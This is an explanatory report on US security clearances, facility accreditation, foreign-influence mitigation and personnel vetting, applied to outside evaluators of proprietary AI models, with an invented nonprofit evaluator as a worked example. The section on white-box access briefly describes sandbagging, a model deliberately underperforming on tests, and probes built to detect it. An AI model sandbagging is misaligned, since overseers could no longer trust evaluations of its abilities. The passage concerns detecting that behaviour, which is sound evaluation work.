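# Security Clearances and Facility Accreditation for Outside Verifiers of Proprietary Systems

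## What outside verifiers are and why their access is controlled

An outside verifier is a person or organisation that examines a system it did not build and does not own. Armed forces and space agencies have used outside verifiers for decades to check the software in submarines, aircraft and spacecraft. Much of that software is secret or commercially sensitive, so the verifier's organisation, its staff, and the rooms and computers they will use need approval first. In the United States, the government grants most of these approvals through security clearances, which cover people and organisations, and accreditation, which is the formal approval of a room or computer system for work at a stated level of sensitivity.

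AI developers now face a similar problem. Evaluators (outside verifiers of AI models or of a developer's safety practices) want to look inside closely guarded models, but the developers worry about leaks and theft.

### Independent verification and validation

Engineers call the formal version of this checking independent verification and validation, or IV&V. NASA's *IV&V Overview* describes verification as checking whether the software at each phase meets that phase's requirements ("Are we building the product right?"), and validation as checking whether it meets the needs of the mission and the customer ("Are we building the right product?"). A navigation program could pass verification but fail validation if it computes exactly what its specification demands, but the specification leaves out a situation that the spacecraft will meet. The current engineering standard, IEEE 1012-2024, covers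 hardware and whole systems as well as software. IEEE (2025), a professional body for engineers, published it to replace the 2016 version.

Developers verify and validate their own work. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) adds a check by a separate organisation, and NASA follows IEEE in dividing that organisation's independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) best explains the reasons for this division.

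Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of the problem. A fresh view catches subtle errors that the developer's tests miss. The reviewers should also have their own tools where they can, because a fault in a shared compiler or simulator can hide the same error from both teams.

Managerial independence means that someone outside the organisations that develop the system is responsible for the review. The reviewers choose which parts to examine, which techniques to use, when to do the work (within the overall schedule) and which problems to pursue. The Council also wanted them to report their findings to the developers and the system's managers at the same time, which leaves the developers no chance to soften the findings first.

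Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the review budget. Otherwise, a programme short of money can divert the reviewers' funds, or cut those funds when the findings are unwelcome. NASA funds its IV&V Program through its Mission Support Directorate, though projects may also buy services directly.

Real arrangements often fall short of all this. The National Research Council described four forms:

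- In classical IV&V the reviewers have all three kinds of independence. On the Trident submarine programme, one US Navy laboratory wrote the software and a separate one reviewed it.
- In modified IV&V a different company does the review but answers to the same managers as the developers. The Shuttle's outside reviewers worked this way.
- In internal IV&V the developer's own staff do the review and report to different managers from the development team.
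- In embedded IV&V the reviewers belong to the development contractor and share its managers, so their independence rests on personal diligence and integrity.

Despite the name, an embedded evaluator of AI is an outsider who works inside a developer's offices and systems for a period. The peer pressure that worried the Council could still affect such a person. But the US Air Force told the Council that findings arrive later the further reviewers are from the developers' daily work, which is a reason to accept some of that pressure.

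NASA set up its IV&V Program in 1993, following recommendations from the Council and the presidential commission on the *Challenger* accident. *SWE-141*, a requirement in NASA's software engineering handbook, mandates IV&V for human spaceflight projects, projects costing more than $1 billion, and some cheaper projects that carry high-priority payloads. The handbook rules out even a perceived conflict of interest between reviewer and developer.

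### Why deep access worries the owner

A reviewer who sees only the finished product can test only its behaviour. NASA's reviewers therefore examine the requirements, the architecture, the detailed design and the source code. NASA's *SWE-042* requires project managers to get the source code from developers electronically, in a form that NASA can modify. This is partly so that the agency can do its own static analysis, which searches code for errors without running it. An earlier NASA standard required contracts to specify the reviewers' access to people as well as to products.

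Contractors sometimes resist sharing their source code. As NASA acknowledges, they often reuse their own code across projects, and some would rather keep it on a website where they control access. NASA never got source code for everything its partners delivered for the International Space Station, because the partners feared exposing their contractors' proprietary data. The agency then had to open talks with all the partners about how much code its control centres needed to see to deal with faults in orbit.

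Owners have reason to control access, because every extra person who has it could copy the material, lose it, or be tricked into exposing it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions*, which defines terms for US contractors doing classified work, describes an insider threat as the risk that someone with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Verifiers also tend to have other clients, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators who review several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

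An outside verifier's access is harder to manage because the verifier is independent. A company can choose what its own employees see, and can discipline or dismiss them. An independent verifier has a different boss and budget, and is supposed to decide for itself where to look. This independence makes its findings credible, but it also puts the verifier beyond the owner's ordinary means of control. Vetting is one way to compensate.

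### Four kinds of protected information

Which vetting rules apply depends on the legal status of the information, and people outside the field easily run the categories together.

Classified information is the narrowest. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify something only if four conditions all hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
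2. The US government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
3. It concerns one of a list of subjects, such as weapons systems, intelligence or technology relating to national security.
4. The official decides that disclosure could reasonably damage national security, and can describe the damage.

The levels follow the expected harm: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

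Export-controlled information includes technical data needed to design, build, test or repair items on the US Munitions List, whether or not it is classified. Access depends mainly on the recipient's nationality. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, giving such data to a foreign person is a "defense service" whether it happens in the United States or abroad, so showing a drawing to a foreign colleague in a US office can raise the same legal problem as emailing it overseas.

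Controlled unclassified information is material that the government creates or holds, or that someone else holds for it, and that a law or policy requires or permits agencies to protect. It excludes a private body's own data, kept in its own systems, that neither came from the government nor was made for it.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The owner decides who sees it and protects it mainly through contracts, so NASA tells its project teams to settle intellectual property rights, licensing and copyright in the contract's statement of work.

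One piece of software can fall into several categories. Missile guidance code might be classified, subject to export controls and based on a contractor's trade secrets, and a reviewer would have to satisfy all three sets of rules.

An AI company's unreleased model usually starts out as a trade secret, and the company's secrecy alone does not make it classified. If the company built the model for itself and the government neither owns nor controls it, the model does not meet the ownership condition in the executive order on classification, however dangerous it may be. The Obama administration also barred officials from classifying anything in order to "restrain competition". A Top Secret clearance therefore gives its holder no right to see such a model, and anyone who has the company's permission can examine it without a clearance and break no classification rule.

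A model that a company builds for the government, or puts under government control, could meet the ownership condition. Nuclear weapons are covered by a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act. The definition of Restricted Data in the Code of Federal Regulations covers "all data" on the design of atomic weapons and does not mention who owns it. That rule could apply to an evaluator who tests whether a model can provide information about bomb design.

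The government can also classify its own tests of a model that remains proprietary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. It also directed them to design a voluntary scheme through which developers would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, subject to conditions on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. A government tester might then need a clearance to learn what the test is and also have to meet the developer's terms to use the model. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had still not published its framework as of mid-October 2026, so it was unclear which models the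 framework covers.

### The four controls

For classified work, the US system breaks the decision to let an outsider in into four smaller ones.

| Control | Question it answers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (facility clearance) | Is this organisation eligible for classified information up to a given level? | The government agency responsible for its security |
| Person (personnel clearance) | Is this individual eligible for classified information up to a given level? | A government agency |
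| Need-to-know | Does this person require this particular information for an authorised task? | An authorised holder of the information |
| Room and computer (accreditation) | Is this room or system fit for work at this level of sensitivity? | The government agency responsible for the information |

None of these is enough alone. A facility clearance, despite its name, applies to an organisation, and under the Code of Federal Regulations it does not authorise that organisation to store classified material. A cleared individual must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know before seeing any classified information.

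With a trade secret, the owner answers all four questions. It can run background checks, which are an employer's own screening and give no right to see classified information, or it can insist that the work happen on its own machines. This control is in tension with managerial independence, because the verifier is supposed to choose what to examine while the owner decides what the verifier needs to know. NASA can settle such disputes in advance because it pays for the software and can write access into the contract. An AI evaluator usually has no such leverage, since companies often submit to outside assessment voluntarily.

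### How much of a model an evaluator can see

The most sensitive part of an AI model is its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Evaluators can do a good deal without a copy, and Charnock and colleagues sort the possibilities into three access levels, each combining a degree of access to the model, a degree of information about it, and a length of time.

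At AL1, or black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. They can also use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. For example, they can ask that version for help with a cyberattack and grade the answers. A refusal from the public version would not show whether the model was able to help. Evaluators cannot test every input a model might receive, so results depend heavily on which prompts they think to try.

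AL2, or grey-box access, adds the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own data) and to see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word or word fragment. If a model answers multiple-choice questions on handling pathogens straight away, a single query gives an AL2 evaluator the probability that it picks the right option. An AL1 evaluator has to ask each question many times to estimate that probability, and if the true rate is 30%, a hundred tries still leave a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. But an evaluator who collects enough log-probabilities may also be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

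AL3, or white-box access, lets evaluators read and change a model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it works, and fine-tune it towards an objective of their own design. They could train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. From the outside, a sandbagging model can look like a weak one. White-box access also carries the greatest risk, because evaluators might use what they see to reconstruct some of the model's parameters or even its weights.

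AL3 does not require the developer to hand over a copy of the weights. Evaluators can work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies, but in January 2026 they reported that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model.

Verifiers also need enough time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues would allow more at AL3. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

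### An invented evaluator

Suppose a US-based nonprofit evaluator has 30 staff, 12 of whom are not US citizens. One of its directors lives abroad, and a foreign foundation supplies 20% of its funds. An AI company has agreed to let it examine the internals of an unreleased model, and the evaluator has eight weeks to do so.

The work needs AL3 access. Eight weeks is 40 working days, twice the European minimum, so the time looks ample unless vetting takes up much of it. The model is the company's trade secret, so classification law does not require anyone at the nonprofit to hold a clearance.

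If the company or the government asked for defence-style vetting anyway, the nonprofit would have to explain substantial foreign ties. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a "foreign interest" to include any person who is not a US citizen or national, and any legal entity organised under another country's laws. This covers the foundation and 40% of the staff. Whether it covers the director depends on the director's nationality, not home address.

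## Clearing the verifier's organisation

The first of the four controls, the facility clearance, covers the verifier's organisation. The rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The manual's term for the decision is an "entity eligibility determination".

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes most of these decisions. It acts for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies and covers an estimated 90 to 95% of US classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress.

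### Finding a sponsor

An organisation cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, it needs a sponsor, either a government office that awards contracts or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The organisation must exist under US law and be in the United States or its territories. It must also need classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government requirement, and wanting to be ready for future classified work does not qualify.

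The manual's definition of a "classified contract" includes licences, agreements and grants as well as ordinary purchase contracts, so a nonprofit with a government grant could qualify. A sponsor can also start the process during bidding, if bidders need classified information to compete.

The sponsor usually proves the need with DD Form 254, the contract security classification specification. This form describes the classified information the contractor will see and how the contractor must protect it. Agencies may issue it with the request for bids. But in the *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, companies said they rarely see the form before the government awards the contract. This leaves newcomers stuck, because they need the form to get a sponsor and may need the clearance to win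 the contract. One company drafted the form for its government customer and still went through four to six versions over weeks or months.

MITRE's evidence comes mostly from industry, which has an interest in lighter rules. The headline figure of 6,734 companies also overstates participation, since 105 organisations took part and the rest are companies represented by the participating consortia and service providers. Still, the complaint about sponsors is specific, as six interviewees thought that government contracting staff were unprepared to sponsor companies or did not know how.

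A cleared contractor often knows the process better, but smaller companies told MITRE that they accept lower profit margins when they work under such a sponsor, and that the sponsor may gain access to their intellectual property. If an outside verifier's sponsor is also the company whose system it is reviewing, that company can decide whether the review happens at all, which undermines the verifier's managerial independence.

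### Key managers and yearly checks

Once it has a sponsor, the organisation must send DCSA documents about its ownership and structure, and fill three posts:

- The senior management official is accountable for the whole operation and cannot delegate that accountability.
- The facility security officer runs the day-to-day protection of classified information.
- The insider threat program senior official sets up and runs a programme to spot employees who might misuse their access.

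All three must be US citizens, barring exceptional circumstances, and must hold personnel clearances at the same level as the organisation's. eCFR's *Procedures* lets one employee hold more than one of these posts, which helps small organisations.

The organisation must also list anyone else with a majority stake or the power to influence its management or its classified work. DCSA can require these people to obtain clearances, or it can let the board exclude them. To exclude someone, the board formally declares that the person will have no access to classified information and is not in a position to harm the organisation's performance of classified contracts. Other employees can apply for clearances at the same time, but the organisation can be cleared before they are.

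A facility clearance lasts until DCSA ends it, which it may do once the organisation no longer needs access. The organisation must inspect its own security at least once a year and write a report on what it found and fixed. The senior management official then certifies to DCSA, in writing, that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know the results, that the organisation has corrected the problems, and that management supports the security programme.

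These self-inspections matter because government reviews are patchy. Defense Department guidance calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, but GAO reports that DCSA completed only about a third of the required reviews in fiscal year 2023. In 2025 it completed 4,634 reviews while overseeing more than 12,500 cleared facilities, so for many organisations the self-inspection was the only check that year. Self-inspections evidently miss problems, since DCSA officials say they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late. In 2023 DCSA proposed several options for expanding its workforce, including one with 230 more representatives to carry out reviews, but by September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of the options.

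### Access without storage

An organisation needs separate approval to store classified material, because its facility clearance is based on who owns and runs it, how it has behaved, and whether a foreign power could influence it. Approval for storage depends on the safeguards at a particular site, such as approved containers and alarms.

Many organisations need only the first approval, because their staff do all their classified work at government sites or at other contractors' premises. One DCSA centre oversees about 5,000 such organisations, or 40% of the programme. An outside verifier could easily be one of them, since it can often examine a system on the owner's premises and would then not need a secure building of its own.

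The term "facility clearance" obscures this distinction. MITRE found that newcomers confuse the clearance with approval of a physical space, and that some are put off because they think they must pay for a secure building. One company already had the equivalent approval from an intelligence organisation but did not recognise the Defense Department's name for it, so it repeated the whole process unnecessarily. MITRE wants the government to use the term "entity clearance" instead.

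Oversight of organisations that store no classified material may be limited. In all 12 focus groups that GAO held with DCSA's regional staff, participants reported that the centre responsible for these organisations had too few people and did little to reduce risk.

### Foreign ownership, control or influence

DCSA must also decide whether the organisation is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct the organisation's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm its classified work. That power can come from shares, a contract or influence over who joins the board, and it can count even if nobody has used it.

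The organisation declares its foreign ties on a questionnaire, Standard Form 328. If it answers yes to any question, DCSA judges how much the tie matters. It weighs several factors together, including:

- any record of espionage against US targets
- the organisation's record of obeying US law
- the sensitivity of the information it would see
- the size and source of the foreign stake
- whether a foreign government owns or controls part of the organisation

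Two organisations with identical foreign stakes can therefore get different answers, depending on which country is involved and what they want to see.

The form itself can take a long time to complete. An industry representative complained that a question on agreements with foreign persons is so broad that companies spend months gathering details of irrelevant commercial deals, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the industrial security programme. She also objected that DCSA makes universities follow a process designed for companies, and a nonprofit evaluator might object for the same reason.

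If the foreign influence does not come from ownership, the remedies are fairly flexible. The organisation can change or end a loan or contract, reduce its foreign income, show that it could survive without foreign money, or separate the unit that does classified work from the rest. It can also give particular board members responsibility for security.

Foreign ownership calls for more formal arrangements. The examples in this table come from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

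| Arrangement | When DCSA may use it | What the foreign owner keeps | What the foreign owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to put anyone on the board (for example, a British national with 10% of voting stock) | Its ordinary rights as a shareholder | Any access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | The owner does not control the company but may appoint a director (for example, a Danish corporation with 25%) | Its seat on the board | Access to classified information, and any say over the security committee of cleared directors |
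| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | A minority of board seats and a direct voice in the business | A board majority, and freedom from monitoring by cleared outside directors |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Legal title, the financial benefit, and approval of a few major decisions | Its voting rights, which pass to three cleared US citizens |
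| Voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | The financial benefit, and approval of a few major decisions | Its voting rights and legal title, which pass to three cleared US citizens |

A controlling owner has to choose between keeping a say in the company and widening the company's access to classified information. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a say, but the company may need a separate finding that its access serves the national interest before it can see Top Secret information and certain other categories. A proxy agreement or voting trust removes that requirement but leaves the owner as little more than a beneficiary. The three proxy holders or trustees must live in the United States and have no earlier connection to the company or its owner. They need the owner's approval only for major steps such as selling the company's assets, pledging its assets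 or stock as security, merging or dissolving the company, or filing for bankruptcy.

All of these arrangements except the board resolution, which needs only a yearly certification, require an annual compliance report and an annual meeting with DCSA. DCSA may also ask for plans for controlling what non-citizen employees can see, for separating the company's email and networks from the owner's, and for any services the two share. The arrangement is not final until DCSA approves any plans it has asked for.

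A contractor that already holds a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates in good faith over foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), but a new applicant under FOCI gets no access until the remedy is in place. The eCFR text allows a limited clearance without any remedy for a single, narrowly defined contract. A government agency must state that the contractor's access is essential, and the foreign country must normally have an industrial security agreement with the United States.

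### How long it takes and why applications fail

Reviewing and mitigating foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is often the slowest part of clearing an organisation. According to MITRE, this commonly takes 40 weeks or more, on top of the months companies spend on the questionnaire. Final approval of a mitigation agreement and its supporting plans can take years.

Even an organisation with no foreign ties must wait for its three security officials to get their clearances. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that DCSA's latest averages for Secret cases are 59 days for the investigation and 117 days for the decision that follows, a total of 176 days. DCSA can, at its sole discretion, grant the organisation an interim clearance while investigations continue.

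Many applications fail because of paperwork. Government interviewees told MITRE that more than half of companies' first submissions contained errors or lacked documents. The companies did not dispute this, but complained that DCSA pointed out errors a few at a time, so they learned of more only after fixing the first ones. One interviewee said reviewers rejected sponsorship packages because a required fact was in the statement of work instead of the document they expected.

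The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) reported DCSA figures showing that the agency was rejecting more than 50% of sponsorship packages and 70% of the packages that companies submitted for new or upgraded clearances. DCSA responded with a stricter procedure. According to *DCSA Implements Updated Facility Clearance Procedures* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley, an applicant whose package comes back incomplete gets one chance to fix the faults before DCSA removes it from the queue.

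MITRE's finding two years later suggests that first submissions had not improved much, though error rates and rejection rates are different measures. In March 2026 DCSA told the advisory committee that it was drafting a new handbook to reduce rejections. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is paying two companies to develop software that guides applicants through the forms, much as tax software does.

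### The invented evaluator applies

Take the invented nonprofit again, with its 12 non-citizen staff, its director abroad and its foreign funder.

The nonprofit could not apply for a facility clearance, because it has no sponsor. The AI developer could not sponsor it for this job either. A developer without a facility clearance cannot sponsor anyone. A developer that holds one for other government work still could not sponsor the nonprofit, because the nonprofit would be examining a trade secret and would not need classified information for a government requirement. The nonprofit also could not earn a clearance on some other project and then market it to AI companies as a mark of trust, because under the eCFR text, contractors may not use a clearance for advertising or promotion.

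Only classified work would fix this. A government agency could give the nonprofit a grant or contract to run classified tests on the model, or a cleared developer could hire it as a subcontractor on a classified contract. The clearance would cover the classified part of the work, but the developer would still decide how much of its model the nonprofit could see.

If an agency did sponsor the organisation, it would normally have to fill the three security posts from among its 18 US citizens, which is manageable because one person can hold several posts. Most of the other 12 staff would be unable to see classified information because of the rules on vetting individuals.

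The director abroad would probably count as a key manager, because a board member can influence how an organisation runs. The easiest fix, if DCSA agrees, is for the board to exclude the director from classified information. The board would have to declare that the director is in no position to harm the classified work, which is easier to say of an ordinary member of a large board than of its chair. If the board could not honestly do so, the director would have to obtain a clearance or step down, and a director who is not a US citizen would probably have to step down.

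The foreign foundation is harder to deal with. Part 117 sets no percentage of foreign funding at which FOCI begins, so the foundation's 20% share does not settle whether FOCI exists. DCSA would want to know what influence the funding gives the foundation. A grant that lets the foundation choose a director or approve projects looks much more like control than one with no conditions.

The ownership arrangements in the table would fit poorly because a nonprofit has no shares whose votes the foundation could hand to proxy holders. The nonprofit could instead rewrite the grant to remove any say the foundation has over its work, find other donors, or show that it could survive on the remaining 80% of its budget. Replacing the foundation's 20% would be difficult, since it pays for six of the nonprofit's 30 people if the budget is spread evenly across staff.

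The clearance process would not fit into the nonprofit's eight weeks. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on the jobs site ClearedJobs.Net, gives Day 45 as DCSA's deadline for key managers to submit their investigation requests and fingerprints, counting weekends and holidays. A nonprofit that used all that time would have 11 days left. The average Secret investigation and decision take more than three times as long as the whole project, and a 40-week FOCI review takes five times as long, though the two can overlap. An interim clearance would not help until the nonprofit had resolved any FOCI, and the nonprofit could not start the process early without a sponsor and a classified task.

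An agency in a hurry could hire some of the nonprofit's citizen staff directly as consultants. The manual leaves their clearance to the agency's own procedures, so the nonprofit would not need a facility clearance. But those staff would then be working for the agency, and the nonprofit could not run the classified review itself.

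## Vetting the people

A cleared organisation cannot show classified information to its staff until each of them holds a personnel clearance. DCSA also makes most of these decisions, 85% of the federal total according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025).

Suppose a government agency has sponsored the hypothetical nonprofit evaluator to run classified tests on the AI model. An analyst there, one of its 18 US citizens, needs a Secret clearance to take part. She is married to a Dutch citizen, and four years ago she stopped paying her credit card bills after losing a job.

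### Application and investigation

The analyst cannot apply for a clearance on her own. Under the eCFR text, her employer has to decide that she needs classified information for a task on a classified contract, and then request the clearance. The nonprofit must keep such requests to a minimum and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees", so it could not request clearances for all 18 citizens in case they were useful later. It could request one for a recruit before she starts, as long as she has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of getting the clearance.

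She then proves her citizenship with original or certified documents, gives fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her life, including her jobs, homes, relatives, foreign contacts, finances and drug use. The nonprofit's facility security officer checks that the form is complete but may not use the answers for anything else or share them with colleagues. Mistakes at this stage are fairly rare but slow to fix. The Performance Accountability Council runs the government's vetting reforms, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a rejection rate of 2.9% for April to June 2026, with an average of 12.5 days to sort out each rejected case.

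The depth of the investigation depends on the level of clearance. The government is replacing five tiers of investigation with three. The low tier is for jobs with no classified access, the moderate tier covers Secret and below, and the high tier covers Top Secret and some specially controlled information. The FBI was the first agency to use the new standards, in April 2026, and the others have until the end of fiscal year 2027. In either system, investigators start with automated record checks and then, where needed, hold interviews about anything worrying, which for this analyst means the debt and the marriage.

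According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph test or a psychological or medical examination, and the whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average. Already having a clearance may not speed it up.

### How adjudicators decide

An adjudicator, a trained official who weighs the results of the investigation, makes the decision. The criteria are in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also called Security Executive Agent Directive 4. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy for the whole government.) There are 13 guidelines:

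- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and criminal conduct
- finances, alcohol and drugs
- psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. The adjudicator also considers nine general factors, such as how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether she has changed, and whether someone could use the conduct to pressure her. The directive calls this the whole-person concept. It assigns no points or weights. The adjudicator is expected to make "an overall common sense judgment" and to count any remaining doubt against the applicant.

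If an analyst lives with her foreign husband, the foreign influence guideline treats this as a concern only if the relationship increases the risk of foreign pressure or persuasion. The adjudicator would look at which country is involved, what his relatives do and how close the couple are to them. If his parents are retired teachers in Utrecht, she is unlikely to have to choose between their interests and those of the United States. If he came from a country known for spying on Americans and his brother worked in its defence ministry, the same marriage could lead to a denial. Long and deep ties to the United States would help her in both cases.

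The debt raises concerns that she is careless about obligations and that she might do something illegal for money. Say she owed $30,000, has repaid $24,000 and has kept to a repayment plan for the last $6,000. Under the guidelines, it counts in her favour that the debt came from losing a job, provided she acted responsibly afterwards, and that she is making a good-faith effort to repay. Her case would be much weaker if she had ignored her creditors.

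The adjudicator also has to consider the two problems together. A large unpaid debt would be more worrying if she had wealthy in-laws with links to a foreign government, because they could offer to pay it. Since she still owes $6,000 and her in-laws are retired teachers, she would probably get her clearance. The adjudicator could also approve her with a warning about future debts, or with conditions. According to Jones's article *Security Clearance Denial Rates* on the jobs site ClearedJobs.Net, DCSA's conditional clearances cover five of the 13 guidelines, including finances but not foreign influence. DCSA could therefore attach conditions because of her debt, but not because of her marriage.

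The biggest mistake an applicant in debt could make would be to leave the debt off the form. Deliberately hiding a relevant fact is a separate concern under the personal conduct guideline, and it can disqualify someone whose original problem would not have. Under the same guideline, leaking an employer's or client's proprietary information counts as a sign of untrustworthiness, even if none of it was classified. This is relevant to verifiers because their job is to review other companies' secrets.

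### Interim access and appeals

DCSA can let applicants see classified information before it finishes vetting them, normally for up to a year. The eCFR calls this temporary eligibility, though most people still say "interim clearance". DCSA can grant it only if no adverse information has put the person's eligibility in question, so the analyst's debt might rule her out until an adjudicator has reviewed it. DCSA can also withdraw temporary eligibility, and the employee cannot appeal.

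A contractor's employee can appeal a denial of the clearance itself. The government sends her a statement of reasons, and she has 20 days to answer it. She can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which is independent of DCSA. If she loses, she can go to the office's appeal board.

That office also checks the government's case before the employee has to answer it. Its director told the industrial security advisory committee in March 2026 that the office had reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons over the past year and rejected 90 of them as factually or legally wrong, according to ISOO. That is almost 9%, a high error rate for documents that can end a career. ClearanceJobs reviewed summaries of 627 appeals and found that the office upheld most denials, and that financial problems outnumbered all other issues combined.

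### Obligations that come with a clearance

Once DCSA has approved the analyst, she signs a non-disclosure agreement in front of a witness. If she refuses, she gets no access and her employer has to report the refusal. Even after signing, she may see only what she has a need to know.

She also has to report changes in her life, including foreign contacts. According to eCFR, a related directive requires advance approval for unofficial foreign travel, which would include a family holiday in Utrecht. Her employer must report adverse information about her.

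Until recently, the government re-examined cleared people at fixed intervals. It has now largely replaced these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which automated checks send an alert when, for example, a new criminal or financial record appears. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) describes guidance that also requires contractor staff to update their questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level.

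About 984,000 contractor enrolments are now in the system, according to ClearanceJobs. If the analyst missed several debt payments, DCSA could find out within weeks or months instead of years. But companies complain that DCSA gives no deadline for resolving alerts, and an open alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract while she keeps working on her current one. That seems a poor way to manage risk, because she keeps the access that caused the worry.

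### The lifelong duty to submit writing

The standard non-disclosure agreement bars signers for life from revealing classified information. People with access to sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources, methods and activities, sign a second agreement that adds a duty of prepublication review. They must send the government any writing that contains or might be derived from such information before showing it to a publisher or anyone else without clearance. The duty covers fiction and continues after they leave the job. The reviewing agency is supposed to answer within 30 working days.

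The US Supreme Court upheld an agreement requiring prepublication review in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the Court still let it take his profits. A group of former officials later argued that the review system was too vague and slow to be constitutional. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it the next year.

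Because the analyst has only a Secret clearance, she would not have to sign the second agreement. The contract could still restrict her, since DD Form 254 bars contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a classified contract without approval. That would be awkward for an evaluator meant to publish its findings. But this restriction is tied to one contract, whereas a few weeks of access to sensitive compartmented information would put her under a lifelong duty.

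### Non-citizens

The nonprofit's other 12 staff cannot get personnel clearances, because only US citizens are eligible and permanent residents are not. US citizens who also hold another nationality can apply, and under the adjudicative guidelines dual citizenship is not disqualifying by itself.

There is one exception, the limited access authorization. DCSA may grant it to a non-citizen with rare skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, if no US citizen who has a clearance or could get one is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency has to approve it. The authorization never covers:

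- Top Secret information
- nuclear weapons data protected by the Atomic Energy Act
- intelligence information
- information about securing communications
- anything the government has not approved for release to the person's own country
- classified information that another government supplied

Under a special rule, citizens of NATO member countries can sometimes see NATO information for a specific NATO contract. Non-citizens cannot get temporary access while they wait.

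An agency would struggle to justify 12 of these authorizations for the nonprofit. It might justify one for, say, a Canadian who invented the method for reading the model's activations, but it would find a general analyst much harder to justify when 18 of her colleagues are citizens who could apply for clearance. Even the Canadian could not work on a test of whether the model helps people design nuclear weapons if the test used the protected data.

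Britain draws the line differently. Its vetting guidance puts more emphasis on how long a person has lived in the country, since investigators cannot easily check a life spent elsewhere. The usual levels are:

| Level | Typical purpose | Main checks | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Ordinary government work; formally a pre-employment check, not a clearance | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions | No set minimum, but applicants account for long periods abroad |
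| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work close to public figures at risk, or at sites of interest to terrorists | BPSS, a questionnaire, criminal and Security Service (MI5) records | 3 years |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | CTC checks and a credit check | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular unsupervised access to TOP SECRET | SC checks, a fuller review of finances, a long interview and referees | 10 years |

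These periods are guidelines that departments can relax, though some posts are open only to British nationals. A foreign researcher who has lived in London for six years could therefore qualify for Security Check in many jobs. After six years in Washington, the same person could get at most a limited access authorization, and probably wouldn't get one.

### How long it takes

Most of the wait for a US clearance now comes after the investigation ends. In the latest averages ClearanceJobs reports, contractors wait 243 days for a Top Secret clearance: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. They wait 197 days for a Secret clearance, including 21 to start the case.

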